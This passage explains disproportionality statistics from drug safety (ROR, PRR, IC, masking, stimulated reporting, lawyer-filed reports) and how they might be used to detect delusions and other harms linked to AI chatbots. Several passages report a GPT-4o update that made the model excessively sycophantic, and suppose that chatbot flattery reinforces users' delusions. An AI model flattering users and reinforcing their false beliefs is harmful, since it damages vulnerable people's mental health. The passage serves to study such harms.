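An IC of 0 means the harm is reported as often as expected, and an IC of 1 means it is reported about twice as often as expected. A common approximation puts the lower 95% limit at IC − 3.3/√(O + 0.5) − 2/(O + 0.5)^1.5 and the upper limit at IC + 2.4/√(O + 0.5) − 0.5/(O + 0.5)^1.5.

The IC formula adds 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts, which pulls the IC towards zero, most strongly when the counts are small. Suppose a database has one report of a harm with some product, against an expected 0.01. The raw ratio is 100, but the adjusted ratio is 1.5/0.51, or about 3, and the lower limit of the IC is well below 0. With 100 reports against an expected 1, the raw ratio is again 100, but the adjusted ratio is 67 and the lower limit of the IC is 5.7. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. It is Bayesian because the added halves represent a prior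 assumption that most products have no special link to most harms, and a single report is too little evidence to overturn that assumption.

*Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists* (2026), a study of heart and kidney drugs, uses the customary thresholds.

| Measure | Usual threshold |
|---|---|
| ROR | At least 3 reports, and a lower 95% limit above 1 |
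| PRR | At least 3 reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4 |
| IC | A lower 95% limit above 0 |

These are conventions, and researchers combine them differently. The heart and kidney study accepted a result only if it passed all three and a fourth Bayesian measure, while *Cardiovascular Safety Landscape of ADT in Prostate Cancer Treatment* required only the ROR and PRR to agree. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) asks analysts in its *GVP Module IX Addendum I* to define their criteria objectively where they can. Objective criteria matter more as the number of comparisons grows. An analyst who checks ten harms for each of five chatbots makes 50 comparisons. If none of the harms were linked to a product and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 72% chance that at least one ROR crossed its threshold by luck.

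### Semaglutide and suicidal thoughts

Semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy, treats diabetes and obesity. In July 2023 the European Medicines Agency began reviewing reports of suicidal thoughts in people taking it or a related drug, liraglutide. In August 2023 Schoretsanitis, Weiler and colleagues searched the WHO's global database for such reports (*Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality*, 2024). It held 36,172,078 reports, of which 30,527 concerned semaglutide, 77,266 concerned suicidal ideation and 94 concerned both. The other cells of the two-by-two table can be calculated from these counts by subtraction.

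| | Suicidal ideation | Anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Semaglutide | 94 | 30,433 |
| All other drugs | 77,172 | 36,064,379 |

The ROR from these counts is 1.44, and the published figure is 1.45, with limits of 1.18 and 1.77. The expected number of reports is 65, which gives an IC of about 0.5 with a lower limit just under 0.2. Semaglutide therefore crosses the threshold on both the ROR and the IC. But the PRR is 1.44, well below its threshold of 2, so an analyst who relied on the PRR would not have flagged the same 94 reports.

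The choice of comparison drugs made a bigger difference than the choice of formula. When Schoretsanitis and colleagues compared semaglutide with drugs that doctors prescribe for the same conditions, the ROR rose to 3.86 against metformin, 4.24 against orlistat and 5.56 against dapagliflozin. In every comparison, about 31 in 10,000 semaglutide reports mentioned suicidal ideation. The figure for all other drugs was 21 in 10,000, while the published ratios imply about 8 for metformin and between 5 and 6 for dapagliflozin. The full database includes antidepressants and other psychiatric drugs, whose users are often suicidal before they start taking them, and this probably explains much of the difference.

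Comparing drugs for the same illness removes some of that distortion, but people who take semaglutide to lose weight may still differ from people who take metformin for diabetes. Among reports that also listed an antidepressant, semaglutide's ROR was 4.45. When the researchers excluded those reports, the ROR fell to 1.28 (1.03 to 1.60) and the IC no longer crossed its threshold. Researchers can't tell from the database whether semaglutide affects people with depression more or the depression itself accounts for part of the excess.

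The ROR for completed suicide was 0.10, from 6 reports where about 60 would be expected. The ratio is probably low because many suicide reports for other drugs concern overdoses in which the drug was the means of death, and few people would choose semaglutide for that. It should not be read as evidence that semaglutide prevents suicide. When the researchers pooled all the suicide and self-injury terms, the ROR was 0.55, so a broad case definition would have hidden the excess of suicidal ideation.

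The results for liraglutide differ even more. Against all other drugs in the WHO database, its ROR for completed suicide was 0.18. *Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events* (Seijas-Amigo, Salgado-Barreira and colleagues, 2026) compared its weight-loss version with other weight-loss drugs in American reports and found an ROR of 18.11, a hundred times as high. That estimate rests on 14 reports for liraglutide and 6 for all the comparison drugs combined, so a few more reports could change it greatly. *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Suicidal Ideation* (Ruggiero, Mascolo and colleagues, 2024) used European data on suicidal events of all kinds and found that semaglutide's ROR was 2.05 against the related drug dulaglutide but 0.51 against liraglutide. Seijas-Amigo and colleagues note that reviews by the FDA and the European Medicines Agency later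 judged it unlikely that these drugs cause suicidality.

### Which reporting biases cancel out

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out that raw counts of AI incidents depend on how often harm occurs, how many people use the system, and how willing they are to report it. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) can remove the effects of the last two under one condition.

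Suppose that D people develop delusions and M people suffer miscellaneous other harms while using product A or the comparison products B. Suppose also that the chance of a report is a product factor, p, multiplied by a harm factor, h. The product factor might be high because a chatbot has an easy complaints page, and the harm factor might be high because delusions alarm relatives. The four cells are then:

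a = D(A) × p(A) × h(D)

b = M(A) × p(A) × h(M)

c = D(B) × p(B) × h(D)

d = M(B) × p(B) × h(M)

In ad/bc, every p and every h appears once on the top and once on the bottom, so they cancel:

ROR = [D(A)/D(B)] ÷ [M(A)/M(B)]

The number of users also cancels, because it multiplies both D and M for each product. The ROR is therefore the true rate of delusions in A relative to B, divided by the same ratio for other harms. It equals the relative rate of delusions only if other harms are equally common among both groups of users.

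Suppose product A's users suffer 1,000 delusions and 2,000 other harms, and product B's users suffer 500 and 1,000. A's users report 6% of other harms and B's users report 2%, and both groups are five times as likely to report a delusion as another harm. Product A then gets 300 delusion reports and 120 other reports, and product B gets 50 and 20. A has six times as many delusion reports as B, although it has only twice as many delusions. The difference in reporting rates cancels in the ROR, which is exactly 1 because both products have 2.5 delusion reports for every other report.

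The reporting odds ratio (ROR) is still biased when people over-report one harm for one product. If delusions linked to product A are twice as likely to produce a report as the two factors predict, the ROR doubles. Publicity that ties delusions to a named chatbot would inflate the ROR.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* relied on a form that a support group called the Human Line Project put on its website, and the form illustrates both kinds of bias. Relatives can tick a box for ChatGPT, Replika, Character.AI or JanitorAI, but must type in the name of any other chatbot. If that puts off some relatives of Gemini users whatever the harm, the effect cancels out in the ROR. Differences between relatives and users can still bias it. Relatives named ChatGPT in 79% of their accounts, against 58% for people describing themselves, and they also mentioned most delusional themes more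 often. Pooling the two groups could therefore raise ChatGPT's ROR for delusions even if the chatbots were equally harmful. Analysts should calculate the ratio separately for each group before combining the results.

### An invented chatbot table

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a regulator has collected 2,000 reports about chatbots, 1,360 of them about product A.

| Invented data | Delusions | Other problems |
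|---|---|---|
| Product A | 700 | 660 |
| All other chatbots | 200 | 440 |

The ROR is (700/660) ÷ (200/440), or 2.33, with limits of 1.91 and 2.84. In drug safety, this would be a clear excess worth investigating, but publicity could account for much of it. If news stories about product A and delusions had doubled the number of delusion reports about product A, the ROR without the stories would be 1.17.

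The PRR for the same table is only 1.65, below its threshold. Delusions make up 45% of these reports, and when a harm is this common, a ratio of shares is always closer to 1 than a ratio of odds. The PRR is also less resistant to bias. The product factor cancels, but the harm factor cancels only when there is no true difference between the products. Suppose that, before newspapers covered the subject, people had been a tenth as likely to report delusions with any chatbot. Product A would have had 70 delusion reports and the other products 20 between them, while reports of other problems would have been unchanged. The ROR would still have been 2.33, but the PRR would have been 2.21. General publicity would therefore have moved the PRR from above its threshold to below it without any change in the products.

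The IC has a different weakness in that it stays low for the largest chatbots, because their own reports raise the expected number. Product A's expected number of delusion reports is 612, so its IC is only 0.19, with a lower limit of 0.07. Product A accounts for 68% of all reports, so even if every delusion report in the database concerned it, the ratio of observed to expected reports would be only 1/0.68, or 1.47, and its IC about 0.56. Schoretsanitis and colleagues' comparison with dapagliflozin shows the same effect in real data, with an ROR of 5.56 but an IC of only 0.70. For chatbots, the ROR is the better main measure, with the IC as a check on small counts.

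### When one product hides another

ChatGPT is the chatbot in 126 (68%) of the 185 accounts in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*. Character.AI has 15, Gemini 8, Claude 7 and Grok 5. *Facial Skincare Adverse Event Atlas and Safety Signals From openFDA Cosmetic Reports*, which applies disproportionality analysis to cosmetics, checks for this kind of concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares. The index for the named chatbots is about 0.47, close to the 0.5 that two products with equal shares would give.

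A dominant product with many delusion reports raises the benchmark against which its rivals are compared. Drug-safety researchers call this masking. Suppose a smaller chatbot, product B, accounts for 100 of the 640 reports in the bottom row of the invented table, 40 of them about delusions. B has an ROR of 0.81 when compared with all the other chatbots, but leaving product A out of the comparison raises it to 1.58 (1.02 to 2.46), which crosses the threshold. A regulator who made only the first comparison would not flag B.

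Masking can be severe in real databases. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* examined reports to the FDA of bone tissue death, using 34 drugs as negative controls, which are drugs expected to have no link with the harm. Without masking, the ROR for such drugs should be near 1, but the median was 0.16. A few bone drugs and HIV drugs, some the subject of lawsuits, accounted for 58% of all cases. Removing their reports raised the median to 0.38, and removing steroid reports as well raised it to 0.44.

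The weight-loss drugs are a smaller example. In the American data, semaglutide's ROR for suicidal ideation was 1.39 (0.99 to 1.94), just short of the threshold. But 73 of the roughly 164 comparison reports of suicidal ideation were about one product, a combination of naltrexone and the antidepressant bupropion. Leaving that product out of the comparison group raises semaglutide's ROR to about 2.1 (1.5 to 3.1). Seijas-Amigo and colleagues' conclusion that semaglutide had no signal for suicidal ideation therefore depends on including that product in the comparison group.

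Analysts can check for masking by calculating every ratio with and without the largest product. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* ran a similar check on methylphenidate, which made up 51.3% of its comparison pool. The researchers replaced the pool with reports about all children's medicines, and methylphenidate still showed no strong signal, so its large share of the original pool had not hidden one. They add that important masking is uncommon in large databases because thousands of products dilute the effect of any one. Masking could be more common in a chatbot database, which would have perhaps a dozen products.

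### Too few reports of the right kind

The smaller chatbots may also have too few reports to produce a signal. Delusions were clearly present in 102 of the 185 accounts, so about 4.4 of Gemini's 8 reports would be expected to describe delusions by chance. If all 8 had described them, the lower limit of the IC would still have been −0.4. The lower limit of the ROR would have been 0.85, after adding 0.5 to each cell because one cell would be zero. Neither limit could have crossed its threshold however many of the 8 reports described delusions, so a regulator could not conclude anything from the absence of a delusion signal for Gemini.

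Disproportionality analysis also needs reports of problems unrelated to the harm. Drug databases contain many of these (99.7% of semaglutide's reports concerned something other than suicidal ideation), but a support group for people whose mental health suffered collects almost none. Suppose that product A doubles the rate of both delusions and dependence. It might have 200 reports of each, while an equally popular rival has 100 of each. The ROR for delusions compared with dependence would be 1, because both harms doubled. If each product also had 1,000 complaints about failed logins, the ROR for delusions compared with those complaints would be 2. A chatbot reporting scheme should therefore invite complaints about lost files, billing and logins. Complaints about wrong answers would be a less suitable comparison, since a chatbot that flatters users may both give more wrong answers and reinforce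 more delusions.

Not knowing the model version also dilutes a signal. If one version of a chatbot has an ROR of 5 for delusions and accounts for a tenth of the product's reports of other harms, and the remaining versions have an ROR of 1, the product as a whole has an ROR of 1.4. The support-group study's form for relatives asked for the platform but not the version.

Dates can sometimes make up for missing information. In the same study, only 86 of the 185 accounts gave a month of onset, mostly between April and September 2025. OpenAI acknowledged in April that an update to its GPT-4o model had made it excessively sycophantic, and ChatGPT gained memory across conversations in the same month. Comparing periods could not separate the effects of sycophancy and memory. ChatGPT was also gaining users, but this would not change the ROR if it increased reports of all harms by the same proportion.

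### What to compare a chatbot with

Fusaroli and colleagues call the choice of comparator a significant challenge even for drugs. For chatbots, each candidate answers a different question.

| Comparator | Question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Other chatbots | Does one chatbot have more reports of the harm than its rivals? | Cannot detect a harm that all chatbots share |
| Earlier versions of the same chatbot | Did an update change the pattern? | Few reports identify the version, and press coverage changes over the same months |
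| Search engines | Do chatbots differ from an older way of finding information? | Few people would think of reporting a delusion about a search engine |
| Social media | Do chatbots differ from other online products that people use for hours? | Complaints centre on other harms, such as bullying and eating disorders |

The natural starting point is to compare a chatbot with other chatbots, since people can report the same harms about all of them on the same form. But their users may differ considerably. In Chung and colleagues' review of news articles, all ten articles about Character.AI concerned minors, while most of those about ChatGPT concerned adults, so analysts would have to compare users of similar ages. Comparing chatbots with each other would also miss a harm that they all cause equally. If every chatbot doubled the risk of delusions, each would have a reporting odds ratio of about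 1.

Comparing chatbots with search engines or social media could in principle reveal a harm common to all chatbots, but reporting biases can't be assumed to cancel out in that comparison. Suppose 100 of 1,000 chatbot complaints mention delusions, but only 2 of 1,000 search-engine complaints do, because hardly anyone connects search engines with delusions. The ROR is about 55, but most of that difference could arise because people have learned to suspect chatbots more than search engines.

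Earlier versions of the same chatbot are probably the best comparison group for studying an update, because the brand and most of the users stay the same. Analysts should choose their main comparison group before they see the counts, and publish the results for the others too. If an excess appears against both rival chatbots and earlier versions, one badly chosen comparison group is less likely to explain it.

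### No published analysis for chatbots

Searches of PubMed, arXiv and the wider web found no published disproportionality analysis of chatbot harms. The closest study is *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), which models how the number of incidents changes over time. It uses the AI Incident Database, which held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The model is designed to distinguish a rise in risk from a rise in attention. It uses proxies for the number of users, corrects for reporting delays, and includes Google search trends as a measure of public attention. It does not calculate whether a harm is reported unusually often with one chatbot.

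Chung and colleagues' news data allow a rough calculation. Suicide was the outcome in 27 of 49 coded articles about ChatGPT and 8 of 12 about other platforms. The ROR for ChatGPT is 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 2.31), so the data are compatible with odds from about a sixth to more than double those for other platforms. All 12 articles about psychiatric hospitalisation concerned ChatGPT. Adding 0.5 to each cell gives an ROR of 8.3 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to about 150).

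Even these limits are too narrow, because they treat each article as independent. The collection has about twice as many articles as cases, so several articles may concern the same death. The age difference between the platforms also distorts the ratio. Among articles with a coded severity, 19 of 21 about minors described a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults. The calculation mainly shows that a usable database would need to cover many more people, with one record per person that includes an age, a product and a date.

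### What a published analysis should state

Anyone who publishes a disproportionality analysis for chatbots can follow READUS-PV, a guideline that 34 specialists from universities, drug companies and regulators wrote for reporting these studies. In *The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection*, Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024) say the guideline was needed because more than 75% of published studies left out information readers need to understand and repeat the work, and more than two-thirds over-interpreted their results. The guideline has 14 items for the main text and four for the abstract.

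It distinguishes a "signal of disproportionate reporting", which is only a statistic past its threshold, from a safety signal. The first becomes the second only after someone checks the result against other evidence and, where possible, reads the individual reports. In the invented table, product A has a signal of disproportionate reporting. It would have a safety signal only if a review of the 700 accounts, or a good sample of them, supported the result.

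The title should identify the study as a disproportionality analysis and name the database. The methods section should state the date the researchers extracted the reports, how they removed duplicates, which terms they grouped as the harm, and why they chose their comparator and threshold. Just as a drug study specifies the active ingredient, a chatbot study should specify whether "ChatGPT" means the app, a particular model or every product built on that model. Researchers should also say how they handled reports that named two chatbots, which the support group's form allows.

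Researchers should report every ratio with its confidence limits, along with the results of any further checks. In a companion paper with detailed instructions, *The REporting of A Disproportionality Analysis for DrUg Safety Signal Detection*, Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024) recommend also reporting the four cells of the table and the expected number of reports, so that readers can test for masking or try another formula. They also ask researchers to discuss unusual patterns, such as reports that came from litigation, and to declare their own part in any legal action. Both points apply to chatbots, since 42 of the 45 news articles in which Chung and colleagues could code legal action mentioned a lawsuit.

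The discussion must make clear that the method cannot prove causation or measure how often a harm occurs. It should not present a low ratio as evidence that a product protects against a harm, or use ratios to rank products by safety. A chatbot company therefore should not advertise an ROR of 0.8 for delusions as evidence that its product is safer than a rival's.

Researchers who follow the guideline can still draw conclusions that are too strong. Schoretsanitis and colleagues cite READUS-PV and list confounding and missing information among their limitations. They still suggested, based on their findings, adding a precaution about psychiatric disorders to semaglutide's package insert, although the guideline discourages recommendations based on disproportionality alone. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* argues that nobody has shown that READUS-PV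 reduces false alarms, and suggests testing it on published analyses.

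## Separating stimulated reporting from a real rise in harm

When a newspaper describes a man who became deluded while using a chatbot, some readers recognise a relative in the story. They may then report an illness they had never linked to a chatbot, or a link they had suspected but told nobody about. Deleting these stimulated reports would lose real cases, but keeping them all could lead analysts to mistake a rise in reporting for a rise in harm.

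Publicity can also prompt reports of older cases. Suppose 1,000 users of a chatbot develop delusions every quarter and nobody reports them. After two years, a news story prompts 5% of the 8,000 affected families to come forward, and the regulator receives 400 reports in one quarter. If 5% of newly affected families report after that, the count drops to 50 a quarter. The company may appear to have reduced the harm, even though the number of new cases per quarter stayed the same.

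News stories can also lead a family to blame a chatbot for a breakdown they might once have blamed on cannabis or a week without sleep. Chung and colleagues found that only 4 of the 71 news articles they studied about chatbot harms explicitly mentioned an alternative explanation, and that 38 left the person's psychiatric history unreported or unclear. Relatives who learn about the problem from such articles may leave the same details out of their own reports.

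### How news coverage selects cases

In the same review, Chung and colleagues accepted news articles published from November 2022 onwards, but every article they kept appeared between 16 September 2025 and 19 January 2026. They screened only the first 100 Google News results for each query, so this narrow window may partly reflect how Google ranks recent stories. The dates are therefore not evidence that the harms began that autumn.

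Lawsuits probably explain much of the selection. Chung and colleagues point out that a legal complaint gives journalists named parties, a ready-made narrative and documents such as chat transcripts. Someone who spent two weeks in hospital and recovered usually offers a reporter none of these. In the coded articles, suicides outnumbered psychiatric admissions by about three to one. The same ratio would result if admissions were ten times as common as suicides but journalists were 30 times as likely to cover a suicide.

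### The Weber effect

Reports about a new drug may rise and fall without any news story. In 1984 J.C.P. Weber observed that British reports about anti-inflammatory painkillers peaked around the end of a drug's second year on the market and then declined. Under British guidelines at the time, doctors were supposed to watch new drugs especially closely for two years, which may have helped produce the peak. Later writers often leave out Weber's observation that reports of mild reactions declined while reports of serious ones, such as perforated ulcers, stayed fairly constant.

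*The Weber Effect* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014) looked for the pattern in 334,984 FDA reports on 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010. Reports typically rose for about three quarters and then stayed level. Of the 42 drugs with enough data to test for a decline after the second year, only 6 showed one. The researchers did not know how many patients took each drug, so if use was growing, a level count could hide a fall in reports per patient. However, they cite another study that adjusted for use and also found no Weber effect. More recently, *Diverging Safety Signals* examined European reports on three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy and found the pattern for one, nusinersen.

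The Weber effect is therefore too unreliable to use as a standard correction, and it also fits chatbots poorly. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a Weber peak would fall in late 2024, several months before the cluster of reported delusions in mid-2025. Interest might restart with each new model, but analysts could test that only if reports named the model.

### What happens after a safety alert

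A better-known distortion is notoriety bias, in which people report a harm because they have heard that the product causes it. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* treats notoriety bias and stimulated reporting as synonyms and lists active monitoring projects among the causes.

The largest test of regulatory warnings found little effect on reporting. In *Stimulated Reporting*, Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) studied 100 drugs that had been the subject of an FDA alert. For 43 of them, they also invented a sham alert five quarters before the real one and compared reporting after each. Over two quarters, reports rose by at least 50% after 7 of the 43 real alerts and 7 of the 43 sham ones. Reports of the specific harm named in an alert should respond most strongly, but these rose by at least 50% after 10 of 61 real alerts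 and 14 of 61 sham ones.

However, the sham alerts are a biased comparison, because each was dated a year before the real alert, and growing numbers of reports during that year may have prompted the FDA to act. Reports of the named harm rose by at least 50% in the four quarters after 33 of the 61 sham alerts, but after only 17 of the real ones. The study therefore compares the period after each real alert with a period of unusually fast growth, so it could miss a moderate amount of stimulated reporting. Four of the five researchers also worked for AdverseEvents, Inc., a company that mined the FDA's reports.

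A few drugs did show very large increases. According to the supplement to *Stimulated Reporting*, reports of suicidality with varenicline, a drug for quitting smoking, rose by 1,022% in the two quarters after an alert, and reports of anger and aggression rose by 685%. The next largest increase in the supplement's table was 177%, for blood clots with a contraceptive. Bupropion, escitalopram and pregabalin also had alerts about suicidality, but none of them appears in the table, which covers only harms with at least 20 earlier reports. So an alert about a psychiatric harm can greatly increase reports, but does not always do so.

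Warnings usually coincide with other publicity. Tippett and Chen (2020), in *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting?*, tried to separate their effects by analysing 412,901 FDA reports about 28 groups of drugs over one year. The number of reports rose and fell with FDA safety actions, Google searches and news coverage. It had no significant relationship with the volume of law firms' television advertisements seeking injured patients, even though more than 53,000 of these ran nationally in a year. The correlation with news coverage does not show which came first, because a real cluster of injuries would produce both news and reports.

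Hoffman and colleagues summarise earlier research that includes a case in which publicity changed the reporting odds ratio (ROR) itself. In Australia, a sleeping pill's RORs for amnesia and for sleepwalking and similar behaviour rose after media coverage. This is closer to what might happen with chatbots, since the stories linked a familiar product to strange behaviour that relatives could easily recognise.

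### Isotretinoin and the lawyers

Lawyers can distort the record by filing reports. Lawsuits claimed that isotretinoin, an acne drug, caused inflammatory bowel disease. *Alleged isotretinoin-associated inflammatory bowel disease* (2013) found that lawyers filed 1,944 (87.8%) of the 2,214 reports linking the drug to the disease that the FDA received between 2003 and 2011. Doctors filed 132 and consumers 112. For all drugs and harms together, lawyers filed only 3.6% of reports. The researchers calculated that the lawyers' reports had inflated the isotretinoin signal by a factor of 5.82.

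*Signal mining and analysis of adverse events associated with Isotretinoin* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the count to 2024 and found 5,278 reports, 4,483 of them from lawyers. About 86% arrived between 2009 and 2014, and fewer than ten a year have arrived since 2018. Total isotretinoin reports did not collapse in the same way, so a sudden drop in use cannot explain the change.

The ROR for bowel disease in these data is 579. Deleting the lawyers' 4,483 bowel-disease reports and keeping everything else would lower it to about 87, based on the published counts, which would still be one of the strongest signals for the drug. Doctors and patients had also heard about the lawsuits, which may have prompted some of the remaining reports. Chen and colleagues also cite research suggesting that acne itself, and not the drug, is associated with later bowel disease. Gupta, Ray and colleagues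 (2025) reached the conclusion in their title, *Isotretinoin Does Not Increase the Risk of Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, by following patients' records, which do not depend on anyone deciding to send a report.

Checking a second database does not solve the problem either. In EudraVigilance, the European Union's database, Chen and colleagues found 6,300 bowel-disease reports and an ROR of 831. They cite the general agreement between the databases as support for their findings, but 63% of the isotretinoin reports in EudraVigilance came from outside the European Economic Area, so many of the same American reports may be in both. The public European data also class reporters only as health professionals or others, so outside researchers cannot exclude reports filed by lawyers.

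### An explanation that nobody tested

Researchers often mention stimulated reporting as a possible explanation without checking whether it fits. *Reporting patterns of suicide- and self-injury-related events involving liraglutide, semaglutide, and tirzepatide* (Scavone, Cerasuolo and colleagues, 2026) compared three weight-loss drugs using EudraVigilance reports from 2021 to 2025.

| Drug | Reports for weight management | Suicide or self-injury | ROR against tirzepatide (95% limits) |
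|---|---|---|---|
| Semaglutide | 9,423 | 141 | 2.69 (1.91–3.83) |
| Liraglutide | 2,608 | 37 | 2.54 (1.60–4.01) |
| Tirzepatide | 8,360 | 47 | – |

Scavone and colleagues argue that trials and regulators have found no causal link, so the reports could result from safety alerts that made doctors and patients more aware of suicidality. The ratios are compatible with this. Semaglutide and liraglutide have higher ratios than tirzepatide, and the European review that began in July 2023 started with those two drugs. But tirzepatide's lower ratio could also be because it acts on a second hormone receptor, or because different kinds of patients take it.

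Alerts would have to account for about 88 of semaglutide's 141 reports to explain the whole difference between semaglutide and tirzepatide. The published analysis cannot show whether they did, because it pools all five years. If they did, the ratio should have been near 1 before July 2023 and higher afterwards. The researchers used the date of each report to look for duplicates, so they could also have split the reports at that point. The earlier period would contain few reports about tirzepatide, because European regulators authorised it only in September 2022. Even so, the researchers could have checked whether suicidality made up a larger share of all semaglutide reports after the review began, and whether that share later fell back.

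A difference in who sent the reports is not enough to explain semaglutide's ratio of 2.69. People other than health professionals sent 54.9% of semaglutide's reports and 39.5% of tirzepatide's, counting diabetes patients as well. If only these people reported suicidality, and did so at the same rate for both drugs, semaglutide's ratio would be about 1.4. Publicity could still have made non-professionals more likely to report suicidality with semaglutide than with tirzepatide. Testing that would require a separate ratio for each type of reporter, which the paper does not give.

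The data also include neither dates of onset nor a comparison drug from outside the group, so stimulated reporting and a difference between the patients taking each drug both remain reasonable guesses.

### Correcting a series of chatbot reports

In the invented table from the previous section, product A had 700 reports of delusions and 660 of other problems, and its rivals had 200 and 440, for an ROR of 2.33. Suppose publicity now adds 300 delusion reports about product A and changes nothing else:

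ROR = (1,000/660) ÷ (200/440) = 3.33

The 95% limits are 2.75 and 4.05. They account for chance but not for publicity, so more stimulated reports would make the wrong estimate look more precise. If publicity had instead doubled all of product A's reports, the ratio would have stayed at (1,400/1,320) ÷ (200/440) = 2.33.

Duplicates should be removed first, because every later step depends on the count. Famous cases are the most likely to appear several times, but a loose matching rule would also delete reports about different people. If 1,000 reports were spread evenly over 50 ages, two sexes and 12 months of onset, about 416 pairs would match on all three by chance. Using the exact day of onset would cut this to about 14 pairs. Staff should therefore check each computer match against the reporter's account and the location, rather than delete matches automatically.

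Analysts should plot reports by both the date the illness began and the date the report arrived. If publicity has only prompted people to report older cases, the reports will cluster after the news story, but the onset dates will be spread over the previous months or years. If harm rose in April, onsets should rise from April even if families did not report them until August. Analysts can also check the delay between onset and report. *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* measured the share of reactions that reached the manufacturer within two weeks of onset, both in a drug's first six months on sale, when company representatives visited doctors every few weeks, and in the following six months. A sudden change in this delay for chatbot reports would suggest that reporting habits had changed.

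Analyzing cases by date of onset does not remove the bias completely, because people are more likely to remember and report a recent illness than an old one. It would also exclude more than half of the support-group accounts described earlier, because they give no month.

Analysts can also split the series at the first major news story, official warning or lawsuit, and calculate the ratio from the earlier reports alone. An excess that already existed cannot be the result of later publicity. Most reports usually arrive after the split, however, so the early ratio is less precise. If a tenth of the original invented reports had arrived before it in the same proportions, the ROR would still be 2.33, but with limits of 1.25 and 4.37. With a twentieth of them, the lower limit would be 0.96 and the signal would disappear. The date of the split has to come from the news record, because an analyst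 who chooses it after seeing the counts can pick one that supports almost any explanation. Tippett and Chen describe a lawsuit over the epilepsy drug Neurontin in which an expert witness shaded four years of a graph of suicide reports and labelled them "publicity bias", without measuring how much publicity there had been.

Separating the types of reporter keeps the later reports in use. Suppose the 3.33 above breaks down like this:

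| Invented data | Product A: delusions | Product A: other | Rivals: delusions | Rivals: other | ROR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 150 | 150 | 60 | 100 | 1.67 |
| Everyone else | 850 | 510 | 140 | 340 | 4.05 |

The clinicians' ratio has limits of 1.13 and 2.47, both above 1, so they also report an excess, though a much smaller one. Part of the public's higher ratio may come from publicity. A regulator who relied only on clinicians would set aside 850 of the 1,000 delusion reports, including most of those about people who never saw a doctor. Clinicians also read the news, so their ratio has some of the same bias.

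Dropping lawyers' reports is a blunter version of the same step. Suppose lawyers filed 300 of product A's 1,000 delusion reports, but the families of 100 of those people would have reported anyway. Deleting all 300 removes those 100 as well and gives an ROR of 2.33, when it would have been 2.67 without any lawyers. For chatbots, deletion could also remove some of the best-documented cases, because lawsuits often uncover full transcripts. A better rule is to exclude lawyers' reports from the ratio, for every product and every harm, but keep them for the review of individual cases. If a relative or doctor reported the same person before the lawyer did, that earlier report should stay in the count.

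Negative-control harms are problems that publicity should not affect, such as billing errors and failed logins. If delusion reports about product A rise 43%, from 700 to 1,000, while its billing complaints rise 10%, general growth in users and complaints explains only part of the increase. Delusion reports are still about 30% higher than expected (1.43 / 1.10 = 1.30). This comparison deletes no reports, but it can hide a real harm if the control responds to the same cause. For example, a chatbot that became more absorbing might produce both more delusions and more paying customers with billing problems.

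Analysts also cannot tell from billing complaints whether the remaining 30% comes from more delusions or from publicity about them. For that, they need a control that publicity would affect but the suspected cause could not. One such control is delusions that began before a chatbot's update but that people reported after the news broke. If reports of these older delusions rise as steeply as reports of newer ones, the update is a poor explanation for the rise.

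### The cluster of onsets in mid-2025

These checks matter for the most suggestive pattern in the chatbot reports so far, the cluster of onsets between April and September 2025 in the support-group accounts. Many accounts are undated, and if many of those concern older illnesses whose dates people had forgotten, the true cluster is less pronounced than it appears.

At least four things changed at about the same time. OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in late April and withdrew it within days. It gave paying customers memory across conversations in April and began giving other users a lighter version in June. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 400 million in February to about 800 million in October. In May and June, major American news outlets began running stories about users with delusions.

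| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophantic update | A sharp rise in late April, confined to ChatGPT, that fades after the withdrawal | More onsets among people who used the updated version than among people still on the old one that week |
| Memory across conversations | A lasting rise that starts when each group of users gets the feature | More onsets with memory on than off, among people with similar hours and kinds of use |
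| Growth in use | A gradual rise in step with the number of users | A steady number of onsets per million users |
| Press coverage | A rise in reports about all the chatbots in the news, including reports of older illnesses | A peak that moves to later months when researchers repeat the survey |

The update is the easiest explanation to test because it has the clearest date. But it cannot explain the whole cluster, since the reported onsets continue for months after OpenAI withdrew it. Allan Brooks, for example, had his long conversation with ChatGPT in May. The version OpenAI restored may also have been too agreeable, but then the cause would be GPT-4o in general, and the onsets should have started to rise when people first used that model in 2024.

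Memory better fits a cluster lasting several months, since the feature stayed in place. Researchers could use its staggered release to test whether it matters. If it does, onsets should have risen in April among paying users and only from June among free users. Because paying users are also heavier users, researchers would need to look at the change within each group rather than the difference between them. The support group's accounts would need to include who was paying, and OpenAI could supply the rest of the data from its records.

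Growth in use can explain a gradual increase in cases but not a steep one. If the number of users doubled between February and October and the risk per user stayed constant, monthly new cases would roughly double over the same period. If onsets in July were five times those in February, growth would leave at least a 2.5-fold increase unexplained. Growth would also not explain a fall in onsets after September, because the number of users kept rising. That fall may not be real, since people who become ill shortly before a survey closes have little time to recover, find the form and fill it in.

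Press coverage could produce both the rise and the fall without any change in risk. People who read a story in June and looked for help would mostly have had in mind a crisis from the past few months. The best check would be to repeat the survey, ideally among people who had not answered before. If a round in late 2026 still finds an excess of onsets between April and September 2025, something probably did change in those months. If most of the new accounts date from mid-2026, the 2025 cluster mainly reflects people's tendency to report recent events.
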